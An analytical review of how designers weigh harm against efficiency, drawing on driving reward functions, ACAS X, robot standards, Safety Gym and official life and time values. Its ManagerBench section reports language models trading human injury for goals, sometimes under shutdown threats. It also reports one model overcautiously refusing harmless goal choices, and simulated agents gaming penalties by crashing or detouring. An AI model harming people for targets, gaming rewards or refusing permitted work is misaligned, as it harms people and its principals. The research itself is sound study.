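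Some researchers would defend the small penalties as a practical necessity. A car that has just started to learn crashes constantly. If each crash loses 50,000 points, the car may learn that staying still scores better than driving at its present skill, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a car that already drives fairly well. They can also start training with a low collision weight and raise it to the value they want as the car improves. The low weight is then temporary, and the final reward function still describes acceptable driving.

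Their reply seems right in principle, but it requires designers to know the final value. Eight of the research teams they contacted explained how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. A penalty of 10 chosen this way reflects what worked with one learning algorithm on one set of roads, so we can infer very little from it about how bad the researchers think a collision is.

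Knox and colleagues also found that the reward functions in at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded driving style as well as results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no hand-tuned weights.

### Reward functions since the survey

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most papers add up the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The most common safety term is a fixed penalty, which is the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They note that this number is hard to interpret on its own. None of the industry safety standards they examined defines safety in a way that a designer could put into a reward function. The only method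 they found for checking reward functions was a set of manual tests by Knox and colleagues, which they consider hard to apply to something as complex as driving.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the reward terms in CARLA studies by purpose, to help researchers choose among them. Researchers must still decide how large to make each term. For example, *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) describes its collision penalty as "heuristically chosen" to strongly discourage collisions.

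Several recent papers give enough numbers to apply the parking test roughly. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. *SceneFactory* (2026), a paper on a multi-car simulator, gives 45 points for reaching the goal and deducts 6 for a collision.

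The table includes only the points for arriving and colliding, and parking scores zero. The last column gives the number of collisions per safe arrival at which driving and parking score the same.

| Reward function | Arrival | Collision | H in completed trips | Collisions per safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection paper in the survey by Knox and colleagues | 1 | −10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
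| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| *SceneFactory* | 45 | −6 | 0.13 | 7.5 |

All three recent reward functions would give a higher score to a car that crashed on more than half of its trips than to one that stayed parked. These figures are approximate because the full reward functions contain other terms, some of which penalise risky driving while others make parking less attractive. *SceneFactory*, for instance, deducts points when a car's speed drops below 1 metre per second, to keep it from learning to stop and wait. This also penalises a car for stopping to let someone cross.

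A small penalty in the reward function can understate how strongly training discourages dangerous driving. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), the car scores −5 for any 3.2-second stretch in which it hits something or strays more than half a metre off the road, so hitting a cyclist scores the same as driving onto an empty verge. But the training method also discourages dangerous driving through separate penalties that are not part of the reward.

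Other researchers choose low penalties on purpose. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars by having them drive among one another. Each car gains 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a car with a C of 1 loses as much in a collision as it gains from eight waypoints, while a car with a C near 0 loses almost nothing. The penalties vary so that the simulated roads have many kinds of driver, including careless ones. The trained model receives C as an input, so it can drive cautiously or carelessly depending on the value, and anyone using it in a real car would have to choose that value.

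### The cost table for aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers have also used explicit costs in a system intended for airliners. Large commercial aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses a large collection of hand-written rules to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, in which a computer derives the logic from a cost function.

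*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a method in which designers assign a large cost to a near mid-air collision and small costs to issuing an alert, reversing its direction or demanding a faster climb or descent. A program then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each earlier position of the two aircraft, it calculates the average future cost of every possible instruction, allowing for differences in how pilots may respond, and stores the instruction with the lowest average cost. The finished table covers up to ten million situations, and the aircraft looks up the instruction for its current situation once a second.

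Only the ratios between the costs affect the system's decisions, as with any utility function. If the cost assigned to a near collision were 10,000 times that of an alert and there were no other costs, the system would issue an alert whenever doing so lowered the chance of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000. It would also sometimes not alert when the danger was greatest. In a simplified version of the logic that Kochenderfer and colleagues use as an illustration, this happens when fewer than five seconds remain. Not alerting is consistent with these costs if an alert would come too late to change the aircraft's path, because it would then add a cost without reducing the risk.

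The designers set these costs by repeated adjustment, not by deriving them from the value of the lives on board. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how they adjusted the costs through nine versions of the logic over fifteen months. They simulated each version, compared its behaviour with that of TCAS, listed what was unsatisfactory and changed the costs accordingly.

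Their main measure of safety was the risk ratio, the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. To estimate the ratio, they generated millions of encounters from a model based on nine months of American radar records. To measure unnecessary alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had been active.

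The first three versions gave fewer alerts overall than TCAS, but more of the disruptive alerts that tell pilots to climb or descend. The team therefore raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the one the system advised. The last version gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS, and its risk ratio was 1.48%, about 59% lower than TCAS's 3.60%.

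Raising the cost of an alert without changing the cost of a near collision lowers the relative weight on safety. All nine versions were still much safer than TCAS, perhaps because the new logic better accounts for uncertainty about where the aircraft are and how pilots will respond. The team could therefore give up some of the safety improvement to reduce disruption.

Fewer alerts may also improve safety. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations, and the team tracked features of alerts that might lead pilots to misunderstand or distrust the system. Besides the immediate disruption, an alert may affect how a pilot responds to the next one.

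The clearest value judgment in this process is the requirement by Holland and colleagues that ACAS X do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. They did not have to decide how many unnecessary alerts to accept to prevent one near collision, as long as they could find a design that reduced both. If two designs both beat TCAS, but one is safer and the other gives fewer unnecessary alerts, the rule can't determine which is better, so experts still had to judge the final balance. The team examined both near collisions that the system caused and those it failed to prevent, but gave more attention to the first. This emphasis resembles the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

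According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, changing the costs in the table is one of three ways to adjust ACAS X, and a near collision has the highest cost. None of the costs that Holland and colleagues describe depends on how many people are on board or how badly a collision would hurt them. The designers penalise coming too close, which is easier to define in a simulation than a collision and happens more often.

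### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach of nuTonomy, a company that developed self-driving cars. Designers rank rules by importance instead of giving them weights. Censi and colleagues caution that their examples illustrate the approach and are not the company's exact specification.

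Each rule scores outcomes by how badly they break it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the time the car spends above it. For harm to people, the proposed score is the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies. If the car cannot avoid hitting someone, braking as hard as it can still lowers the score. The system also never reports that a problem has no solution, because it can always choose the least bad outcome.

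Some rules in a rulebook may have no ranking relative to each other. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A breaks more seriously than B, A breaks some higher-ranking rule less seriously. When designers put all the rules in a single order, this comparison becomes lexical priority, with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom.

Censi and colleagues write that nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and they estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen groups. They consider every ranking below human safety open to discussion. They think national or global regulations, not engineers, should settle the rankings that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

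One of their experiments shows how much a ranking can matter. A car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards it. One is in the car's lane, going the wrong way, and the other is in the opposite lane. The experimenters limit braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so the car would need almost 13 metres to stop even if the other vehicles stood still. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If collisions that are the car's fault rank above those that someone else causes, it stays in its lane and hits the oncoming vehicle at a higher speed. Many people would want to debate whether a car should hit harder to avoid being at fault, and a ranking at least makes that choice easy to see.

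Ranked rules can still involve numerical weights, because designers can combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In another experiment, changing one weight changed where the car moved into another lane. Censi and colleagues also suggest that a car could learn from data how much room to leave around obstacles, so that it adapts to local driving habits. They argue that this cannot compromise safety, because the safety rules rank higher. That holds if the car can predict every collision, but when it cannot, the space it leaves helps protect people from its mistakes, so a smaller gap increases the risk.

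A rulebook also ranks complete outcomes, such as "the car hits the pedestrian" or "the car arrives late", not their probabilities. If the car ranked actions by the expected energy transferred to people, lexical priority would make even a tiny reduction in that energy outweigh any delay, so a usable car has to leave some unlikely collisions out of the comparison. Censi and colleagues treat the planning software separately, so the rulebook alone does not determine how unlikely a collision must be before the car may ignore it.

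### Contact limits for industrial robots

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, limits physical contact between industrial robots and people who share their workspace. Under one of its methods, the robot monitors its distance from nearby people and must be able to stop before it reaches them. Under another, the robot may touch someone, but the force and pressure must stay below limits that vary by body part. Heavier moving parts generally must move more slowly to meet the same limit. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates this material.

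The contact limits are based on the point at which people begin to feel pain, a much stricter threshold than serious injury. They are hard constraints on the force with which a robot may press or strike someone, but they don't limit how often it may do so. Installers must judge in their own risk assessment how likely contact is and which parts of the body the robot might touch. If the permitted speed is too slow for the job, they can fence off the robot and run it faster, because the contact limits matter only where the robot can reach someone.

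## Experiments that vary the penalty or force a choice between harm and efficiency

The weights in a reward function determine which trades between harm and efficiency earn more reward, but a machine trained on it may behave better or worse than those weights imply. Researchers test this by training simulated robots with different penalties, then counting how often each robot does harm and measuring how much of its task it completes.

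### Safety Gym

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing training methods. It has three robots: Point, which can turn and move forwards or backwards; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of places, press a series of buttons or push a box around, while avoiding obstacles such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random on every run, so a robot cannot memorise a safe path. The software scores harm separately from the task, adding one point for each step on which the robot does something unsafe.

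Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued against fixing a penalty in advance because designers cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too severe, the robot may learn nothing. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Its designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the training program adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. The fine then acts as λ, the multiplier for a cap on expected harm.

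Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. They trained the robots with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, using each one first without a penalty for harm and then with a penalty that the program adjusted to meet the limit. They also tried Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over 18 tasks, on a scale where PPO without a penalty scores 1 in every column.

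| Training method | Task reward | Harm above the limit | Rate of harm during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO, adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, no penalty | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

With an adjustable penalty, the robots came close to meeting the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of the task reward. The same limit reduced the reward more in crowded layouts, where robots trained using PPO with an adjustable penalty earned 13% of the unpenalised reward, compared with 35% in sparser layouts. Ray and colleagues caution that they tuned each method by hand, so other researchers might get better results with them.

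The Doggo robot did worst. Without a penalty, it learned to run and scored well. With an adjustable penalty, it almost met the limit but did little or none of its task, earning no reward under PPO and about 5% of the usual reward under TRPO.

Ray and colleagues defend limits by arguing that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing harm further no longer matters much. This is plausible for bumping into vases but less so for injuring people, because every injury prevented matters to someone. Designers who replace H with a limit therefore still have to justify the number of injuries it allows.

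### Changing the size of the penalty

In one of their experiments with fixed penalties, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, whose bound on the necessary penalty appeared earlier, trained a machine to cross a small grid to a goal without entering a square of lava. The machine gained 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 points per step. On a quarter of its moves, the program replaced its chosen action with a random one. The penalty for entering the lava ranged from 0 to 5 points, equivalent to 0 to 50 steps of delay.

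With small penalties, the machine learned routes that often ended early in the lava, which let it avoid losing points on further steps. Large penalties made it safer but slower to learn.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues then had the program calculate the penalty itself. It tracked the highest and lowest total scores expected from any situation and used the gap between them as the penalty. When every move worked as intended, a fairly small penalty kept the machine out of the lava. As moves became less reliable, the program learned a larger penalty and the machine took longer, safer routes. The machine still failed more often, because it started next to the lava and a random move could push it in.

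They also tested this method on a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which any collision ends the run. Plain TRPO, with a penalty of 1 point per collision, learned to collect rewards quickly in short runs that were likely to end in a crash. CPO and TRPO with an adjustable penalty behaved similarly, even with a harm limit of zero. The self-set penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but somewhat lowered the task reward.

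This result seems to conflict with Ray and colleagues' finding that adjustable penalties held harm close to the limit. But their limit allowed 25 unsafe steps per run, and a robot could continue after touching something. A method that can keep a robot to a few dozen bumps may not be able to prevent them entirely.

A higher safety weight can also make a machine fail in an emergency. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid a collision while recovering from a skid in which its rear tyres lose grip. With the original weights, it succeeded in 81.8% of tests. The researchers varied only the safety weight, from 0.4 to 1.2. At 1.2 the car succeeded less often, and they suggest that it had become too cautious to recover from the skid. Success also fell when they reduced the reward for progress, because the car has to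 keep moving to complete the manoeuvre. They tested each setting only 100 times, which gives a typical error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Why a heavily penalised machine stops moving

A machine with a very high safety weight might stay still for either of two reasons. Staying still may score best, or a safe way of moving may score better but the machine stops searching before it finds one, as a car might early in training.

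Doggo's failure looks like a learning problem. The training program lowers an adjustable penalty whenever harm is below the limit, so if the robot had stood still, the penalty would soon have fallen enough to make moving worthwhile again. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) recommends giving simulated drivers enough positive reward alongside their collision penalties, especially early in training. It also describes letting cars reach the goal only if they avoid doing anything bad on the way, so that they learn to drive safely as they learn to reach it.

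Designers can change the collision weight in Sisask et al.'s self-play driving model without retraining it, which makes it easy to compare penalties. Sisask et al. confirmed that changing the weights varied the driving as intended. They tested the model on standard driving routes with every weight set to its maximum, and the car got stuck in 17% of scenarios.

They attribute this to other causes. In some cases, the car pulled out to pass another vehicle and met an oncoming car, and both braked and waited indefinitely. In others, it stopped halfway round a tight turn, perhaps because it had never trained on turns like that. These explanations are plausible, but a test at a single setting cannot rule out that the high collision weight contributed.

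None of these experiments found a range of penalties that works across tasks, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Even on the lava grid, where the task stayed the same, the penalty had to grow as the machine's moves became less reliable. Expressing penalties in seconds of delay would make studies easier to compare, but the penalty needed would still depend on how crowded a place is, how well the machine controls its movements and what else it is rewarded for.

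### Penalising danger before a collision

A larger penalty may not make a machine keep a greater distance. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars. The arm could not sense the pillars, but it could learn their positions from experience because they always stood in roughly the same places. With a penalty only for collisions, it learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of a pillar. Hao then increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 millimetres, a change the arm could not sense. At 55 millimetres, the arm reached its goal without a collision in fewer than 10% of attempts.

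Hao also made the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger, but this produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The arm avoids the penalty whether it misses the pillar by a millimetre or by ten centimetres, and each step loses points, so the best route skims the surface. If the arm can already avoid the pillar, a larger penalty gives it little incentive to move further away. Massiani and colleagues similarly proved that in fully predictable systems, raising the penalty above the threshold changes nothing.

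Adding a penalty for being close worked much better. The penalty began 8 centimetres from the pillar and grew as the arm approached, reaching a quarter of its full value at 4 centimetres and about 56% at 2 centimetres. The arm then kept 4.79 centimetres away and succeeded in more than 88% of attempts at every pillar size, though its path was about 19% longer. But the margin is fixed, so it protects only against surprises smaller than the margin. A warehouse robot trained this way might avoid a worker carrying a box but not one carrying a ladder.

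A collision penalty can also fail when a machine has to wait. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a case from Knox and colleagues, in which a stationary obstacle blocks a car's path. A human driver would wait, but the car may score better by hitting the obstacle once waiting has lost it more points than a collision would. Without discounting, a larger penalty only postpones that point. Making LeTS-Drive's collision penalty ten times larger would extend the car's wait for a pedestrian who would not move from eight minutes to about 83.

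Abouelazm and colleagues end a run without a penalty when time runs out. They also deduct points for risk at every step. Half of this risk penalty depends on whether the car keeps a fixed distance from other vehicles and obstacles. For vehicles following or approaching each other, and for obstacles, the other half depends on the distance the car would need to stop if it accelerated for 0.3 seconds and then braked gently. With their settings, a car heading for an obstacle needs about 9.7 metres at 6 metres per second and about 4 metres at 3 metres per second, so slowing down reduces the penalty well before a collision. For vehicles whose paths cross, the second half depends on the time left before they would collide. This half of the penalty starts at 7 seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds.

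They trained cars with and without the risk term and tested them at simulated intersections without traffic lights. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each outcome. A density of 1 is the most traffic the simulation allowed.

| Traffic density | Risk term | Arrived | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 64.0 | 35.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 73.1 | 19.6 | 7.3 |
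| 0.75 | No | 45.5 | 53.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60.6 | 30.5 | 8.9 |
| 1.0 | No | 36.3 | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | Yes | 48.4 | 38.8 | 12.8 |

In these tests, the risk term gave the cars better information about danger and lowered their collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points. Their average speed stayed nearly the same, and at the lowest density they were slightly faster.

But the cars also left the road far more often, even though this lost them as many points as a collision at top speed. If we count both kinds of failure, the average improvement falls to about 11.5 points. Leaving the road hurt nobody in these simulations, but on a real street the car could hit people on the pavement. Abouelazm and colleagues also didn't compare the risk term with a larger collision penalty, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from grading the risk and how much from giving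 safety more weight overall.

A machine may be able to dodge any event that designers penalise. Sisask et al. deducted points when a car crossed the stop line at a red light. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined, the car had driven around the end of the line, using the oncoming lane. A larger penalty for crossing the line would only have increased the incentive to take this detour.

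### Asking language models to choose between people and goals

Companies increasingly use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to make decisions as well as to write text. Developers of these models usually do not specify a value of H, so researchers have to infer how the models weigh harm by studying their choices.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,440 short management problems. In each, the model has a goal, such as increasing a farm's crop yield, and must choose between an option that achieves the goal but does harm and one that avoids the harm but gives worse results. In 1,428 problems the harm falls on people, such as farm workers who suffer minor injuries. In the other 1,012 it falls only on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefit clearly exceeds the damage. These control problems show whether a model is protecting people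 or simply avoiding anything described as harmful.

Three language models wrote the problems, and 25 people rated a sample of them for realism. They gave the problems involving harm to people 4 out of 5 and the control problems 3.4. To imitate the pressures on a real manager, the problems describe the harm as statistically small, hard to trace and already accepted by competitors, and some include a threat to shut the model down if it misses its targets.

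The table shows how often each model chose the safe option when people were at risk, and how often it chose the goal when only objects were at risk. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, which is low if either is low. For the last column, Simhi and colleagues added the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters."

| Model | Protected people (%) | Chose the goal over objects (%) | Overall score | Protected people after the instruction (%) |
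|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9 | 98.3 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 20.5 | 97.4 | 33.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 97.3 | 60.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 84.6 | 67.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 88.7 | 41.5 | 56.6 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5 | 44.1 | 58.6 | 76.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 89.6 |

The models fail in the same two directions as the simulated robots. The smaller Qwen model almost always accepted harm to people, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave up its goal in 87% of the control problems to protect objects such as furniture. A high safety weight on injury cannot explain Claude's choices in the control problems, because nobody would have been hurt. Claude seems to have avoided harm in general without distinguishing well between harm to people and damage to objects.

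The models also varied in how they responded to the stakes. All of them protected people more often when the harmful option affected 15% of people instead of 5%. When the benefit rose from 10% to 50%, GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models accepted harm more often, as expected if they gave harm a finite weight. GPT-5 and Claude hardly changed. Their behavior looks more like a constraint than a weight, although GPT-5 still chose the harmful option about one time in eight.

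Simhi and colleagues ran these tests in August and September 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about newer models. They counted a refusal to choose as a wrong answer because a safe option was always available.

### From answers to conduct

ManagerBench records only which option a model picks, so it doesn't test whether a model running a farm would do the same. A model running a farm might do less harm, because it could look for a third option that protects the workers and still meets the target, which the test doesn't allow. It might instead do more harm, because it would have to notice the danger for itself, while the test describes the harm in plain words. Some answers also showed that the model suspected a test, and it might choose differently if it thought the consequences were real.

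How harmful a model rates an option does not reliably predict even whether it will choose that option when asked, so such ratings are a poor guide to what the model would give up to prevent an injury. Simhi and colleagues asked models to rate which of two options was more harmful, on a scale where 1 meant that the option serving the goal was much worse and 4 was neutral. For the problems involving people, Qwen-3-8B gave the harshest average rating of any model, 1.07, yet it chose the option serving the goal 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest average, 2.99, and chose that option least often.

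Another approach is to calculate an exchange rate from many choices. If a model were equally likely to accept one injury or 1,000 hours of delay, its choices would imply an H of 3.6 million seconds. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits preferences from language models, calculates utilities from those preferences, and uses the utilities to examine exchange rates and other values. It concludes that the models have coherent value systems and don't merely repeat biases in their training data.

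An exchange rate is meaningful only if the choices behind it are consistent. If a model treats one injury as equal to 1,000 hours of delay, and 1,000 hours as equal to $30,000, it should also treat one injury as equal to $30,000. It should also give the same answers when we describe the same options in different words. Otherwise we can still calculate a rate, but it will partly reflect how we asked the question.

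In ManagerBench, paraphrasing the problems left the results much the same, which suggests that the models were not just reacting to particular phrases. But adding an instruction to achieve the goal changed Gemini's odds of protecting people from about 1.3 to 1 in favour to about 140 to 1 against, so any exchange rate between harm and efficiency based on those answers would have changed too.

Simhi and colleagues point out that this instruction changes the task as well as its wording, so the shift does not show that Gemini's choices were random. But the shift does mean that an exchange rate depends on the instructions as well as the model. If a company measured the rate under neutral instructions and then told the model that only throughput mattered, that rate might no longer apply.

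## Surveys and official values for injury, death and time

Governments might provide a steadier weight than language models do, because many already set one money value for preventing a death and another for an hour of travel. Dividing the first value by the second gives H in hours of delay.

### How small risks become the value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from what people will give up for small reductions in their own risk of dying. In an example from the US health department (HHS, 2021), 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying in a given year by 1 in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies that year, so the VSL is $10 million.

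Nobody in this example has named a price for their own life. The FAA's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis* notes that the term has often misled the public and officials, because the agency is valuing reductions in risk rather than life itself. The $10 million is also a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid larger risks. Someone with savings of $200,000 could make only 200 payments of $1,000, which would lower their risk by 2 percentage points. If we knew which of the 10,000 people was going to die, that person would pay everything they had to live and, as Broome objected, might refuse any sum to die.

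Analysts sometimes measure such small risks in micromorts, a unit that the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced. One micromort is a one in a million chance of death, so at a VSL of $10 million, avoiding one is worth $10.

Economists estimate the VSL from surveys or from wages. Suppose two similar jobs differ in their annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and the more dangerous one pays $1,000 a year more. Workers who take it accept $1,000 for that risk, which again implies a VSL of $10 million. An advantage of wage studies is that people are making choices with real money. But workers may not know how dangerous a job is, or may have no safer job to choose, and either problem makes the extra pay a weaker measure of how they value the risk. Workers are also paid for the risk they take, unlike a pedestrian at a crossing.

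### American values, converted into hours

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) relied on wage studies when it revised its method in 2013. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million in 2025 dollars and $13.7 million in 2024 dollars, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The department adjusts the figure each year for changes in prices and real incomes.

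USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* values travel time as a percentage of hourly income. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for road and freight grant applicants, values ordinary personal travel time at $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars. Dividing $13.7 million per death by $21.80 per hour gives about 628,000 hours, or nearly 72 years, of delay for each death. One micromort is then worth about 38 minutes.

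Injuries count as fractions of a death. American agencies use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries mainly by how much they threaten life. The fractions below come from *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which covers lorries and buses, and the examples come from the FAA. The last column gives the break-even probability for a ten-second delay.

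| Grade | Example | Fraction of VSL | Hours of delay | H in seconds | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Sprained finger | 0.003 | 1,900 | 6.8 million | 1 in 680,000 |
| 2, moderate | Crushed toe | 0.047 | 29,500 | 106 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 3, serious | Crushed hand | 0.105 | 66,000 | 238 million | 1 in 24 million |
| 4, severe | Ruptured spleen | 0.266 | 167,000 | 602 million | 1 in 60 million |
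| 5, critical | Severed spinal cord | 0.593 | 373,000 | 1.34 billion | 1 in 134 million |
| Death | | 1 | 628,000 | 2.26 billion | 1 in 226 million |

Official practice therefore implies a safety weight of about 7 million to 2.3 billion seconds, depending on the injury. These figures are slightly low because the fractions cover only the loss of health and life. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work and other economic costs separately.

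The fleet injured 180 people a year when H was ten million seconds, which is only a little above the official weight for a sprained finger. LeTS-Drive's reward function treats an average collision as equal to 39 minutes of delay, and the official weight for a sprained finger is about 2,900 times that.

With these weights, whether the fleet should slow down depends on how severe the injuries are. The fleet saves 2,778 hours a day and injures someone every two days, so the cars should keep their speed only if an average injury counts for less than about 5,556 hours. If every injury is minor, they should keep their speed. If one in a hundred is fatal and the rest are minor, the average is about 8,150 hours and they should slow down. But if each car carries 1.52 people, the average that USDOT uses, the time saved rises to 4,222 hours a day and the limit to about 8,440 hours, so the cars should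 keep their speed. A designer who uses official values therefore needs a good estimate of both the number of injuries and their severity.

### A railway crossing

USDOT shows applicants how to weigh deaths against delays with an imaginary railway crossing. Trains kill seven people there in ten years and delay 1,000 cars a day by an average of two minutes. A $50 million project would separate the road from the track and prevent both. USDOT values the 0.7 deaths prevented each year at $9.59 million and the time saved each year at $403,155.

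Over ten years of operation, with future amounts discounted at 7% a year, the benefits come to about $57 million and the cost to about $41 million. Saved time makes up only 4% of the benefits. Time could still outweigh lives if enough people were waiting, because the method counts 30 two-minute delays as one hour. If the trains delayed about 24,000 cars a day, the delays would count as much as the deaths.

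Someone who accepts limited aggregation would object to adding up two-minute delays in this way. A defender of the method could reply that the crossing delays the same local people every day, and that a driver who loses two minutes a day loses about 12 hours a year, which is not trivial. That reply is weaker for a delivery robot that makes a different person's parcel ten seconds late each time.

### Why official values still give a range

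The VSL is uncertain. The FAA uses a central value of $13.2 million in 2023 dollars and tells analysts to test their results with values from $7.9 million to $18.5 million. Applying the same proportions to the newer figure gives an H for a death of about 376,000 to 881,000 hours.

The value of time also varies with the type of travel. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists federal values of $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for travel between cities, and notes that federal guidance doubles the value for time spent waiting. At these values, a death equals about 628,000 hours of local driving, 486,000 hours of intercity travel or 314,000 hours of waiting for local transport. A car that used these figures would accept twice as much risk to save people an hour of waiting at a stop as to save them an hour of local driving.

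Injury records add another source of variation. Police usually sort crash injuries into a few broad grades at the scene, and states set their own values for those grades. Alaska DOT&PF's *KABCO Values Effective April 1, 2024* (2024) raised the value of the most serious non-fatal grade from $800,000 to $1.2 million in a year and the value of a death from $11.6 million to $12.5 million. As a result, one death now equals about 10.4 such injuries, down from 14.5. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts reproduces national figures for the cost per crash, in 2016 dollars, in which a fatal crash costs about 17 times as much as one with a suspected serious injury.

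Aviation records often describe injuries only as minor or serious, so the FAA averages the fractions for grades 2 to 5 and counts every serious injury as 0.253 of a death. A crushed toe then counts more than five times as much as it would if the record gave its medical grade. By using a simple average, the FAA also treats severed spinal cords as though they were as common as crushed toes.

Agencies also disagree about whose lives count for more. In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a VSL of about $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult value. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the Commission objected that the evidence came from four surveys, none of them about product safety, and that a person's VSL would halve on their 18th birthday. It added that doubling the figure could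 look like a way of inflating the benefits of regulation. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote research behind the guidance, had told the Commission that the size of any difference between the values for children and adults was uncertain.

For a car, the doubled value would halve the acceptable risk outside a school. The car would also have to estimate the ages of the people it might hit, and using a lower value for older people would provoke strong opposition. The notice mentions the outcry in 2003, when the US Environmental Protection Agency applied a "senior discount" to people over 65.

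### Gross disproportion in British law

British employers must keep spending on safety beyond the point where costs equal benefits. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret this phrase through *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

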